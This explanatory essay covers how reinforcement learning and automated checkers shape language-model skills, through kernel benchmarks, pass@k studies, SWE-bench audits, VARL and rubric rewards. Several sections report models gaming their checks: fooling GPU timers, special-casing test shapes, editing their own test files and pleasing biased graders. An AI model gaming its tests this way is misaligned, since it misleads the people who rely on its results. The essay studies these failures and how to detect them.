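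Li and colleagues argue that such a search is limited to what a fixed model can propose, whereas training improves the model itself. A search also has to start again for each new task, which can be expensive. But the two methods can work together, since a better-trained model will also propose better changes.

On the broader task of speeding up code that trains another model, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup wouldn't necessarily take 13 times as long, because the early gains are usually the easiest and a slow starting program leaves more room for improvement. The increase within a year is still very large. However, the figures measure what finished models can do, not whether expert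 examples helped to train them.

### Why the speed-ups were wrong

In February 2025, six researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels for about $15 each. Its claimed speed-ups were partly due to faults in the evaluation. Sakana's paper listed one kernel as 150 times as fast as the original, but the writer of a post on X, cited by Dai and colleagues, timed it and found that it was three times slower. If both numbers refer to the same baseline, the evaluation was wrong by a factor of 450. The same six researchers later published a stricter set of tests.

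Timing GPU code is difficult because a GPU can work on several things at once. While training CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to put work in extra queues, which made the timer report an 18x speed-up although the computation was no faster. They say people often have to inspect the code carefully to find such tricks. CUDA Agent's timer waits for the GPU to finish and averages repeated measurements, and the agent has no permission to change the scripts that grade it.

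Other kernels were fast because they left out part of the computation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined kernels from seven frontier models. One task was ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the right output was the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the same shape as in the test, and computed ReLU properly for any other shape. The kernel passed with a speed-up of 374x.

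More tests of the same kind wouldn't have caught this, because a kernel that ignores negative numbers will pass any test that doesn't contain one. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 kernels, reached the same verdicts with five random inputs as with a hundred, and concluded that five were enough. Li and colleagues thought five were too few and used 1,000. Zhang and colleagues instead added three hidden versions of each input, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative version caught most of the faulty kernels.

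A loose error tolerance can also let a kernel pass without doing the computation. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another system that searches for programs, tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the right answer is 0.005, a kernel that returns zero passes at 0.01 but fails at 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench tasks whose correct output was zero for every input, because a kernel could solve them by doing nothing.

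The largest error found was in KernelBench's baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have special circuits that can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast, with slightly more rounding, but the baseline didn't use them. A model could therefore appear to beat PyTorch by calling NVIDIA's library with the circuits switched on, even though any PyTorch user can switch them on with one line of code. Correcting the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up on the sequences of operations from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85x.

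Over all tasks, the two corrections lowered GPT-5.5's result from 1.43x to 0.88x, and none of the other six models did better. Models may still be able to beat expert kernels. GPT-5.5 was faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and on the sequences it reached 1.63x with a number format for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default. Each model also had only five separate tries at a task and no feedback, much less help than Kevin or CUDA Agent had.

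CUDA Agent's 2.11x figure could move in either direction under the stricter tests. The team checked each kernel on five random inputs, following the original KernelBench rules, and Zhang and colleagues expect many such results to change substantially under their own rules. But CUDA Agent also banned one common way of falling back on PyTorch's functions, which removes some of the easiest ways to cheat. Its lead over human-written code will remain uncertain until someone runs its kernels through the hidden tests, against a baseline with the special circuits turned on. Its advantage over other models in the same environment is more convincing, since they all faced the same baseline.

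Kernel optimisation is not especially hard to hack. Running time is objective, but a measured speed-up also depends on which inputs the test uses, how much error it allows and what it compares the kernel with. After correcting their tests, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still seemed faster than PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged the same six, and people judged four of these to be real hacks. That rate of under 1% is encouraging, although requiring both reviewers to agree may have missed some hacks. The models that wrote the kernels had also not trained against the new tests. With such training they might learn to hack them, because the four fixed versions of each input are easy to anticipate.

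### From writing kernels to writing tests

For the training runs described here, people wrote the PyTorch programs to be sped up, decided what counted as correct and worked out why some scores were implausibly high. Baronio and colleagues wrote 80 new tasks because KernelBench had no separate test set. People didn't have to write the fast kernels, but they needed to understand how fast kernels work to do most of this. A reader of the first KernelBench results, for example, needed that knowledge to think of asking whether the special circuits were on.

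Experts may still be able to teach models about inventing new methods. FlashAttention is two to four times as fast as the standard method, and uses much less memory, because its inventors reorganised the whole calculation around the chip's memory. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that language models had not yet shown this level of reasoning about hardware at scale. If that is still true, a few kernels with new ideas could be more useful for training than thousands of routine ones. The experiment with three expert kernels in a prompt suggests that a model would also need practice making such ideas work.

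Models can take over some of the testing. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which test cases written by a language model showed that KernelBench had overestimated correctness on single operations by 31%. They suggest having a model read each kernel, guess where it might fail and write inputs to break it. Such tests would be much harder to anticipate than four fixed changes to the input.

People would still have to decide what the tests should allow. Zhang and colleagues accept a kernel that works for only one input size, because engineers often write kernels that way, but they reject one that works only for positive numbers. *LEAP* (2026) accepts only kernels written from scratch, because models can raise their scores by calling an existing library. Calling the library may be what an engineer should do, but it doesn't show that a model can write a kernel. People would also have to decide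 how much memory a kernel may use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory might be a good choice on a GPU with plenty to spare, but it might not run at all on one that is nearly full.

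## How much does success without demonstrations still owe to human text?

AlphaGo Zero's first moves were random, so what it learned about good play came from its own games. Language models that learn to reason without demonstrations, by contrast, have already been trained on human text. The model that became R1-Zero was trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code before its first scored attempt.

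Reinforcement learning may teach new skills to a model pretrained on human text, or it may only make the model use what it learned from that text more reliably. The difference matters most in fields where people have written little down. Even a perfect checker will be of little use there if reinforcement learning only draws out what the model has read, but a good checker and modest initial ability may be enough if reinforcement learning can also build new skills.

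### One attempt or 256

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

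Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 60%, but the trained model no longer tries the approach that the second problem needs, so it never solves that one. The table shows the chance that each model succeeds at least once, averaged over the two problems:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
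|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good for someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems that the base model can solve.

To estimate pass@k, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. With one correct attempt in four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

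Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 steps, its accuracy had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%, or about 43 fewer problems. Accuracy had already reached 25.1% by step 150, when the model could still solve 68.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, so most of the loss came after most of the gain.

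The same crossover appeared in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when it had enough attempts. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

With that many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 that it usually failed, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The programming results looked much the same, and lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass unit tests.

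The evidence that reinforcement learning added no newly solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it removed some. When the team compared six training algorithms on the same test, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, a range that includes the base model's 69.1%. The runs were also short, with 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each. That makes about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total.

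Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. There are far more possible texts than sequences of Go moves, so a language model that began by producing random words would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success possible, but the model then mostly tries the kinds of answers that pretraining made likely.

### Skills the base model didn't show

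Other researchers have reported new abilities after longer or more carefully staged training. An early example was ProRL, a prolonged training run by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in 2025. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did badly. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, made a broader comparison. Across the trained models it covered, more questions lost a verified success than gained one. New abilities may therefore be real but not the usual result.

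To find a clearer case, Sun and colleagues built a small programming language from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. No model could have seen the language before. On one family of new puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO taught it nothing because every attempt scored zero.

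The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This moved the model towards working programs, although it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. When the team switched back to a pass-or-fail reward, the model barely improved for about 450 steps. Its pass rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

The base model may still have had some ability, since a model with an average pass rate of about 0.02% could fail 12,800 times in a row. But training made it reliably do something it had practically never done before, which most people would call learning a skill. The partial credit was a human contribution, since researchers had to design puzzles whose solutions could be partly right. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could combine skills they had practised separately, but they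 did badly on cases that needed a different kind of solution.

To find out when reinforcement learning adds something new, researchers need to know exactly what a model was already trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models (100 million parameters) entirely on program-generated arithmetic word problems. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided it used problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't have this effect.

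This could explain much of the disagreement. Competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, so a base model given hundreds of attempts has little left to gain. The Manufactoria puzzles were new, and partial credit made them just easy enough to solve.

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the pretraining data used one setting for the stories, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data included only two-operation problems in that setting. That 1% still amounted to 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, which is more than people have written about many specialised jobs.

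### The evidence from 2026

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the pass@k comparison with newer models and found the same crossover. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

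They then tested how many of the trained model's choices the base model needed. The base model wrote each solution, but they substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. A typical solution had about 6,200 tokens, so it contained around 250 substitutions, each of which affected everything after it.

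The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered 35% of the gain from training. The trained model also often used "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word by fixed rules made the base model worse. The trained model had apparently learned when a pause was useful, which the fixed rules didn't capture.

The combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model alone. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it learned, because many of its better choices still work when combined with the base model's greater variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that the base model could never have found those solutions.

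The case that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model has read is even simpler for facts, since a model can't learn an author's birthplace by practicing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning still made models much better at trivia questions when they had up to 64 attempts. By 256 attempts, their lead over models without this training had narrowed on every test. The models had read many of these facts but rarely produced them before this training.

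The evidence for new abilities looks stronger on longer tasks, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to find information, starting from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. The researchers conclude that the agent gained abilities the base model lacked, but 16 attempts are too few to establish this. In the AIME experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 42.6% of problems in four attempts after training, compared with 38.6% in 16 attempts before training, yet its lead disappeared when both versions had 256 attempts.

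Demonstrations can affect whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, though the findings conflict. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems. When the fine-tuning examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that another team found models could learn to combine skills without these examples. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning seemed to leave less for reinforcement learning to improve. Reinforcement learning directly after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while reinforcement learning after fine-tuning only made the model more consistent.

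All of these experiments used open models, most of them small. Outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest systems, because companies generally don't release the base models behind those systems. Recent results in research mathematics may be the best sign that training can take a model beyond what it has read. For one of Paul Erdős's problems, an OpenAI model found arrangements of points that most mathematicians had believed impossible. But a new proof can be a long series of familiar steps, and people outside OpenAI can't measure how often the base model would have found the same arrangements.

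### Letting the model set its own problems

The models in these experiments practised on problems that people had written or designed. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model invent its own. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list and doubles every number turns [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2]. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The model then has to work out a missing part, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, given several pairs of inputs and outputs.

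The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This keeps the problems hard but solvable, much as an equally strong opponent in self-play keeps games hard but winnable.

This training raised the average score of a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. But another model, trained from the same version of Qwen on human-written mathematics problems, reached 45.8, so those problems still had value.

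The "zero" refers only to data added after pretraining. The model had already been trained on large amounts of human text and code, and its later training used Python, which people designed. The researchers wrote the prompts, chose the three kinds of problem and decided which programs were valid. They also supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

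The result depended heavily on the pretrained model. The same method added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 16.0 to 19.2. Practice on human-written problems added only 4.5 points to the Llama model, so its small gains seem to be due more to its initial abilities than to the source of the problems.

### What a thousand examples can do

If a model has already acquired most of an ability from text, a few demonstrations should be enough to bring it out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and used no reinforcement learning. They also controlled how long the model reasoned, by cutting it off or by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model,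 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, whereas the fixed rules for inserting the word had hurt the untrained Qwen3 model. In *s1*, the word came at the end of an attempt, and the model had learned from examples how to use the extra time.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of training on 1,000 examples as evidence that reasoning ability is already latent in the pretrained model, and *LIMO* (2025) makes the same case for small sets of examples. The amounts of data support this. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 examples would total only 10 million tokens. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a related model, collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, 100,000 times as much. A set of 1,000 examples could teach a model to keep working and check its answers, but could hardly have taught it algebra.

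However, the developer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already fine-tuned it, so some of the ability may have come from that stage and not from ordinary human text. Solutions from a stronger model may also teach a weaker one new methods, not just draw out an existing ability. Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it performed well above its base model even when both had many attempts. Reinforcement learning did not achieve this in their experiments.

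### Human text or more computation?

The machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra argues that AI is good at some things and poor at others because its training data is uneven. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, he attributes the success of AI programming mainly to the 28 million public code repositories, which record programmers' revisions as well as their finished code. Scientific papers, by contrast, mostly leave out failed experiments and discussions in the lab. He leaves open whether reinforcement learning is necessary at all. It may be the most efficient way to unlock an ability for the first time, but other developers can then give their own models that ability by training them on the first model's answers.

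This fits the s1 result and the weak start of the Llama model. But programming and mathematics also have good checkers, so we can't tell from their success whether the data or the checker mattered more. GPU kernels are a better test because they have a checker but few examples, and models still improved greatly through practice. Von Werra sees no notable signs that models generalise beyond their training tasks, but that is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain in mathematics from practice on programs.

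Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of the opposite emphasis. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* drew on chess and Go to argue that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that build in researchers' knowledge of a field. Many people see large language models as another example because they improved so much with scale.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 reply in ICLR Blogposts, points out that this leaves out the training text. Researchers stopped writing grammar rules by hand, but their models came to depend on far more human knowledge than before, in the form of text. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, whereas someone has to write each useful text. Sutton has since said much the same on a podcast, where he called language models a way of using massive computation but also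 of "putting in lots of human knowledge", and asked whether systems that learn from experience will replace them.

Where a checker exists, the reply goes too far in claiming that text written by models doesn't solve the problem, because those models learned from people. When Python runs a program that a model has proposed, the output can be something that no person knew and the model hadn't learned. AlphaGeometry learned only from diagrams and proofs that a program had generated, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models weren't trained on any human sentences. Their models needed some exposure to the basic skills before practice could help, but a program supplied it.

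The reply is more convincing for subjects that consist of human knowledge. A program can generate any number of arithmetic problems, but it can't work out from first principles what a court decided last month or how people now use a word. However much models practise, they will need new text from people to keep up with such things.

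## What do people add where a checker captures only part of the job?

The maintainer of an open-source program can reject a bug fix that passes every test. The fix might duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or break a feature that has no test. Medicine, law, finance and office work have the same problem. A program can check that a spreadsheet adds up or that a contract names the right parties, but it can't easily check whether the spreadsheet answers the manager's question or the contract protects the client.

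A model trained only against a checker that captures part of the job will improve on what the checker measures, but the rest of its work may get worse. People can cover what the checker misses by providing examples of good work or by writing criteria for another model to apply. They can also audit the checker itself, and recent audits have found more problems than the checkers' users expected.

### Code that passes its tests

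SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 problems from real Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and other features still work.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared these tests with maintainers' judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

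Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some patches were merely badly written, but others broke something else or didn't fix the reported fault.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Maintainers approved hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the rejected ones failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. Maintainer approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, so the gap may have been widening. METR treats this as weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models, and it does not claim that the gap reflects a basic limit on what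 models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is also about a year old.

Current models still differ in ways that tests miss. Snorkel AI, a data vendor, keeps a leaderboard for a benchmark of 36 programming problems that also measures how bloated the code becomes. By one of the benchmark's measures, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each solved about 32% of the steps at their highest listed effort, but Sol's verbosity score was 0.38 and Astra's was 0.16.

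A maintainer's approval isn't a perfect check either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that AI agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown whether the program got faster. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Little about a change at the time of acceptance indicated whether it would need a fix.

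These weaknesses don't apply equally to all AI-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with people and found that, on several measures, quality differed more among the agents than between agents and people. But if maintainers often can't tell which changes will need fixing, a model trained on their approval might learn to write code that only looks finished.

### Tests that reject correct code

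Tests can also fail a good solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very good programmer.

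In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests depended on the function name "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description specified a single repair to a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that made three repairs.

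The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Progress had slowed over the previous six months, so the tests may have limited scores more than the models' ability did.

But models could pass some of the faulty problems because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

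METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. Both results can be right because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, many of which were wrong anyway.

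OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken problems, while engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases counted 249.

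The two reviews differed most on tests that were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers reported this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents reported it in only 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that the agents found the same broad kinds of fault but undercounted them. Nobody had a definitive list of faults to compare with, so the engineers may also have been too strict in some cases.

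In training, a strict test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention gives a good solution no reward unless the model happens to guess or remember the name, and a weak test rewards unfinished work. Both problems arise because the tests came from real projects, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change and could discuss any confusion with colleagues.

Models could in principle write better tests, but their ordinary work doesn't suggest that they usually do. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the explicit checks on the result were weak or missing. A test without such a check may pass whatever answer the code produces.

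Experts can instead design the problems from the start. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. To predict whether a maintainer would accept the code, the grading combines tests with rubrics for things like style and whether the change does more than the task requires. Cognition sells coding tools, so it has an interest in the results, but any benchmark of this kind needs maintainers' knowledge.

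### Combining a checker with human examples

A developer can keep the tests and use human examples to supply what they leave out. Damani and colleagues do this with a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human answers from those of the model in training. The reward for an answer is

C × D,

where C is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks, and a correct one earns more if it resembles human work.

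Suppose that 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while 20% of the model's correct fixes are small edits and 80% are rewrites. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and model fixes, and can only tell these two types apart, its best estimate for each type is

D = human share / (human share + model share).

A small edit then earns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82, and a rewrite earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11, so the model learns to make small edits. The discriminator also keeps learning, so once the model makes small edits 90% of the time, both earn 0.5 and the model has no reason to change further. If it nearly stopped rewriting code, a rewrite would earn almost 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to match the variety of human work, not just its most common form.

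Damani and colleagues compared VARL with RLVR on three tasks:

| Task | Model size | Result with VARL | RLVR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 7 billion parameters | Correct fixes rise from 50% to 65%, with small edits | Similar accuracy, but with very large edits |
| Writing stories | 8 billion | Wins against human stories rise from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but less variety |
| Arithmetic with a faulty checker | 3 billion | Truly correct answers rise from 20% to 60% | Over 96% of answers cheat |

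For bug fixing, the discriminator learned from 22,000 human repairs, and VARL's edits ended up with nearly the same range of sizes as the human ones. A developer could also get small edits by penalising large ones directly, since edit size is easy to measure. Human examples are more useful when nobody can list all the qualities that matter.

Stories have no real checker, so the researchers had a language model, the discriminator, compare each generated story with a human one for the same prompt and pass those it preferred. They had 25,000 human stories to learn from. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the lengths of the generated stories swung back and forth during training, so it was given summaries of plot, characters and style instead. People therefore have to supply the examples and also choose which of their features to imitate.

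RLVR alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were much closer to the human range. However, a win rate of 22% is still far below the human level, since 50% would mean equal quality. One language model judged the stories in training, and a stronger one, GPT-5.5, judged them in the final comparison. No human readers judged the stories, so people might rank the methods differently.

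In the arithmetic task, the model had to reach a target using given numbers, such as 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (54/2 + 29). It returned both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by changing the test. After training with RLVR alone, the model did this in over 96% of its answers, so it solved at most 4% of the problems honestly, down from about 20% before training. With VARL, it solved 60% honestly and cheated in 1%.

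The examples for this task came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them also contained cheating. They still helped because cheating was much less common in them than it would have become in the answers of the model being trained. Cheating in that model's answers rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with the model.

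Multiplying the two scores, rather than adding them, reduces the reward for cheating. If the discriminator gives a cheating answer a D of 0.05, the answer earns 0.05 when the scores are multiplied but 1.05 when they are added. An honest failure with a D of 0.9 would earn only 0.9 by addition, so the model would still do better to cheat. Adding the scores worked much less well than multiplying them in the arithmetic task, but made little difference in bug fixing.

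The more common safeguard, a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, failed to prevent cheating at either strength the researchers tried. That penalty compares the two models one token at a time, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator instead evaluates the whole answer.

VARL keeps human examples in the objective throughout training, as Diplodocus did with human play in Diplomacy. But it needs thousands of examples, and training two models against each other is unstable. The researchers reduced the instability with a good deal of engineering but didn't eliminate it. These experiments don't show whether the gains would be as large for a frontier model, which may already write small, tidy fixes when asked.

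### Turning expert judgement into a score

Some professional tasks are almost as easy to check as a mathematics problem. Barber and Denain describe a simulated Bloomberg terminal, a system that supplies financial data, in which a model has to find the five-year growth rates of several companies. The grader compares the model's figures with the correct ones. In a simulated spreadsheet program, the grader can compare a table of revenue by region with a reference solution. People still have to make the simulations realistic, and one researcher complained that many environments are buggy copies of websites, carelessly made with AI.

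Some tasks, such as making slides from a short brief or advising a patient, have no single correct answer to compare with. For these, an expert can write a rubric with a weight for each criterion. Another model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points to give the reward for reinforcement learning.

The following rubric is an invented example. A parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A doctor might set these criteria:

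| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs urgent medical assessment | +10 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing or feeding | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Explains how to measure the temperature accurately | +2 |
| Suggests waiting at home for a day or two | −10 |

The maximum is 20 points. An answer that plainly tells the parent to seek urgent care, and adds nothing else, gets 13 points, a score of 0.65. A second answer clearly explains the warning signs and how to use a thermometer but suggests waiting until tomorrow, so it gets 5 + 3 + 2 − 10 = 0. A third does everything right and scores 1. GRPO would move the model towards the first and third answers, which score above the group's mean of 0.55, and away from the second.

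If every criterion were worth one point, the first two answers would tie with two points each. The weights therefore contain much of the doctor's expertise. Almost anyone could think to reward an explanation of how to use a thermometer, but it takes medical knowledge to judge that no amount of such advice can make up for a dangerous delay. A lawyer writing a rubric for a contract would also have to decide which missing clause could ruin the client and which would be a minor inconvenience.

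Rubric training can work without ideal answers to imitate. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on HealthBench, a 2025 set of healthcare tasks with rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose modestly, from 42.8 to 47.4. Its score on a general writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1, perhaps because the health rubrics didn't reward other skills.

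Models can also write the criteria. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* presents Rubrics as Rewards, which uses rubric scores with GRPO. In one version, the rubric changes during training as the system compares the model's answers and derives new criteria from the differences. Scale AI claims that these changing rubrics outperform fixed ones written by people and reduce reward hacking when scores are already high.

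One reason may be that a fixed rubric stops being informative as the model improves. If every answer to the parent recommends urgent care, the first criterion adds 10 points to all of them and gives GRPO no training signal. A new criterion that separates the answers restores the signal. But this comparison doesn't show that models write better criteria than experts, because the two kinds of rubric were also written at different times. An expert who saw the model's latest answers might also add useful criteria. The talk's abstract gives no figures, and Scale AI sells training data and environments.

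### Learning to please the grader

A language model that grades answers may give extra credit for length, flattery or confident claims about how good the answer is. As with a weak checker, reinforcement learning can exploit these biases while the training score keeps rising.

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the grading to make the problem visible. In each training run, one grader scored the answers against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer in which it found a certain feature. If that feature was self-praise, for example, an answer with a rubric score of 0.4 that included it would total 0.9 and beat an answer that scored 0.8 without it. The researchers trained the model on the total but could also track the rubric score separately. The rubric score isn't a perfect measure of quality, since it too comes from a language model.

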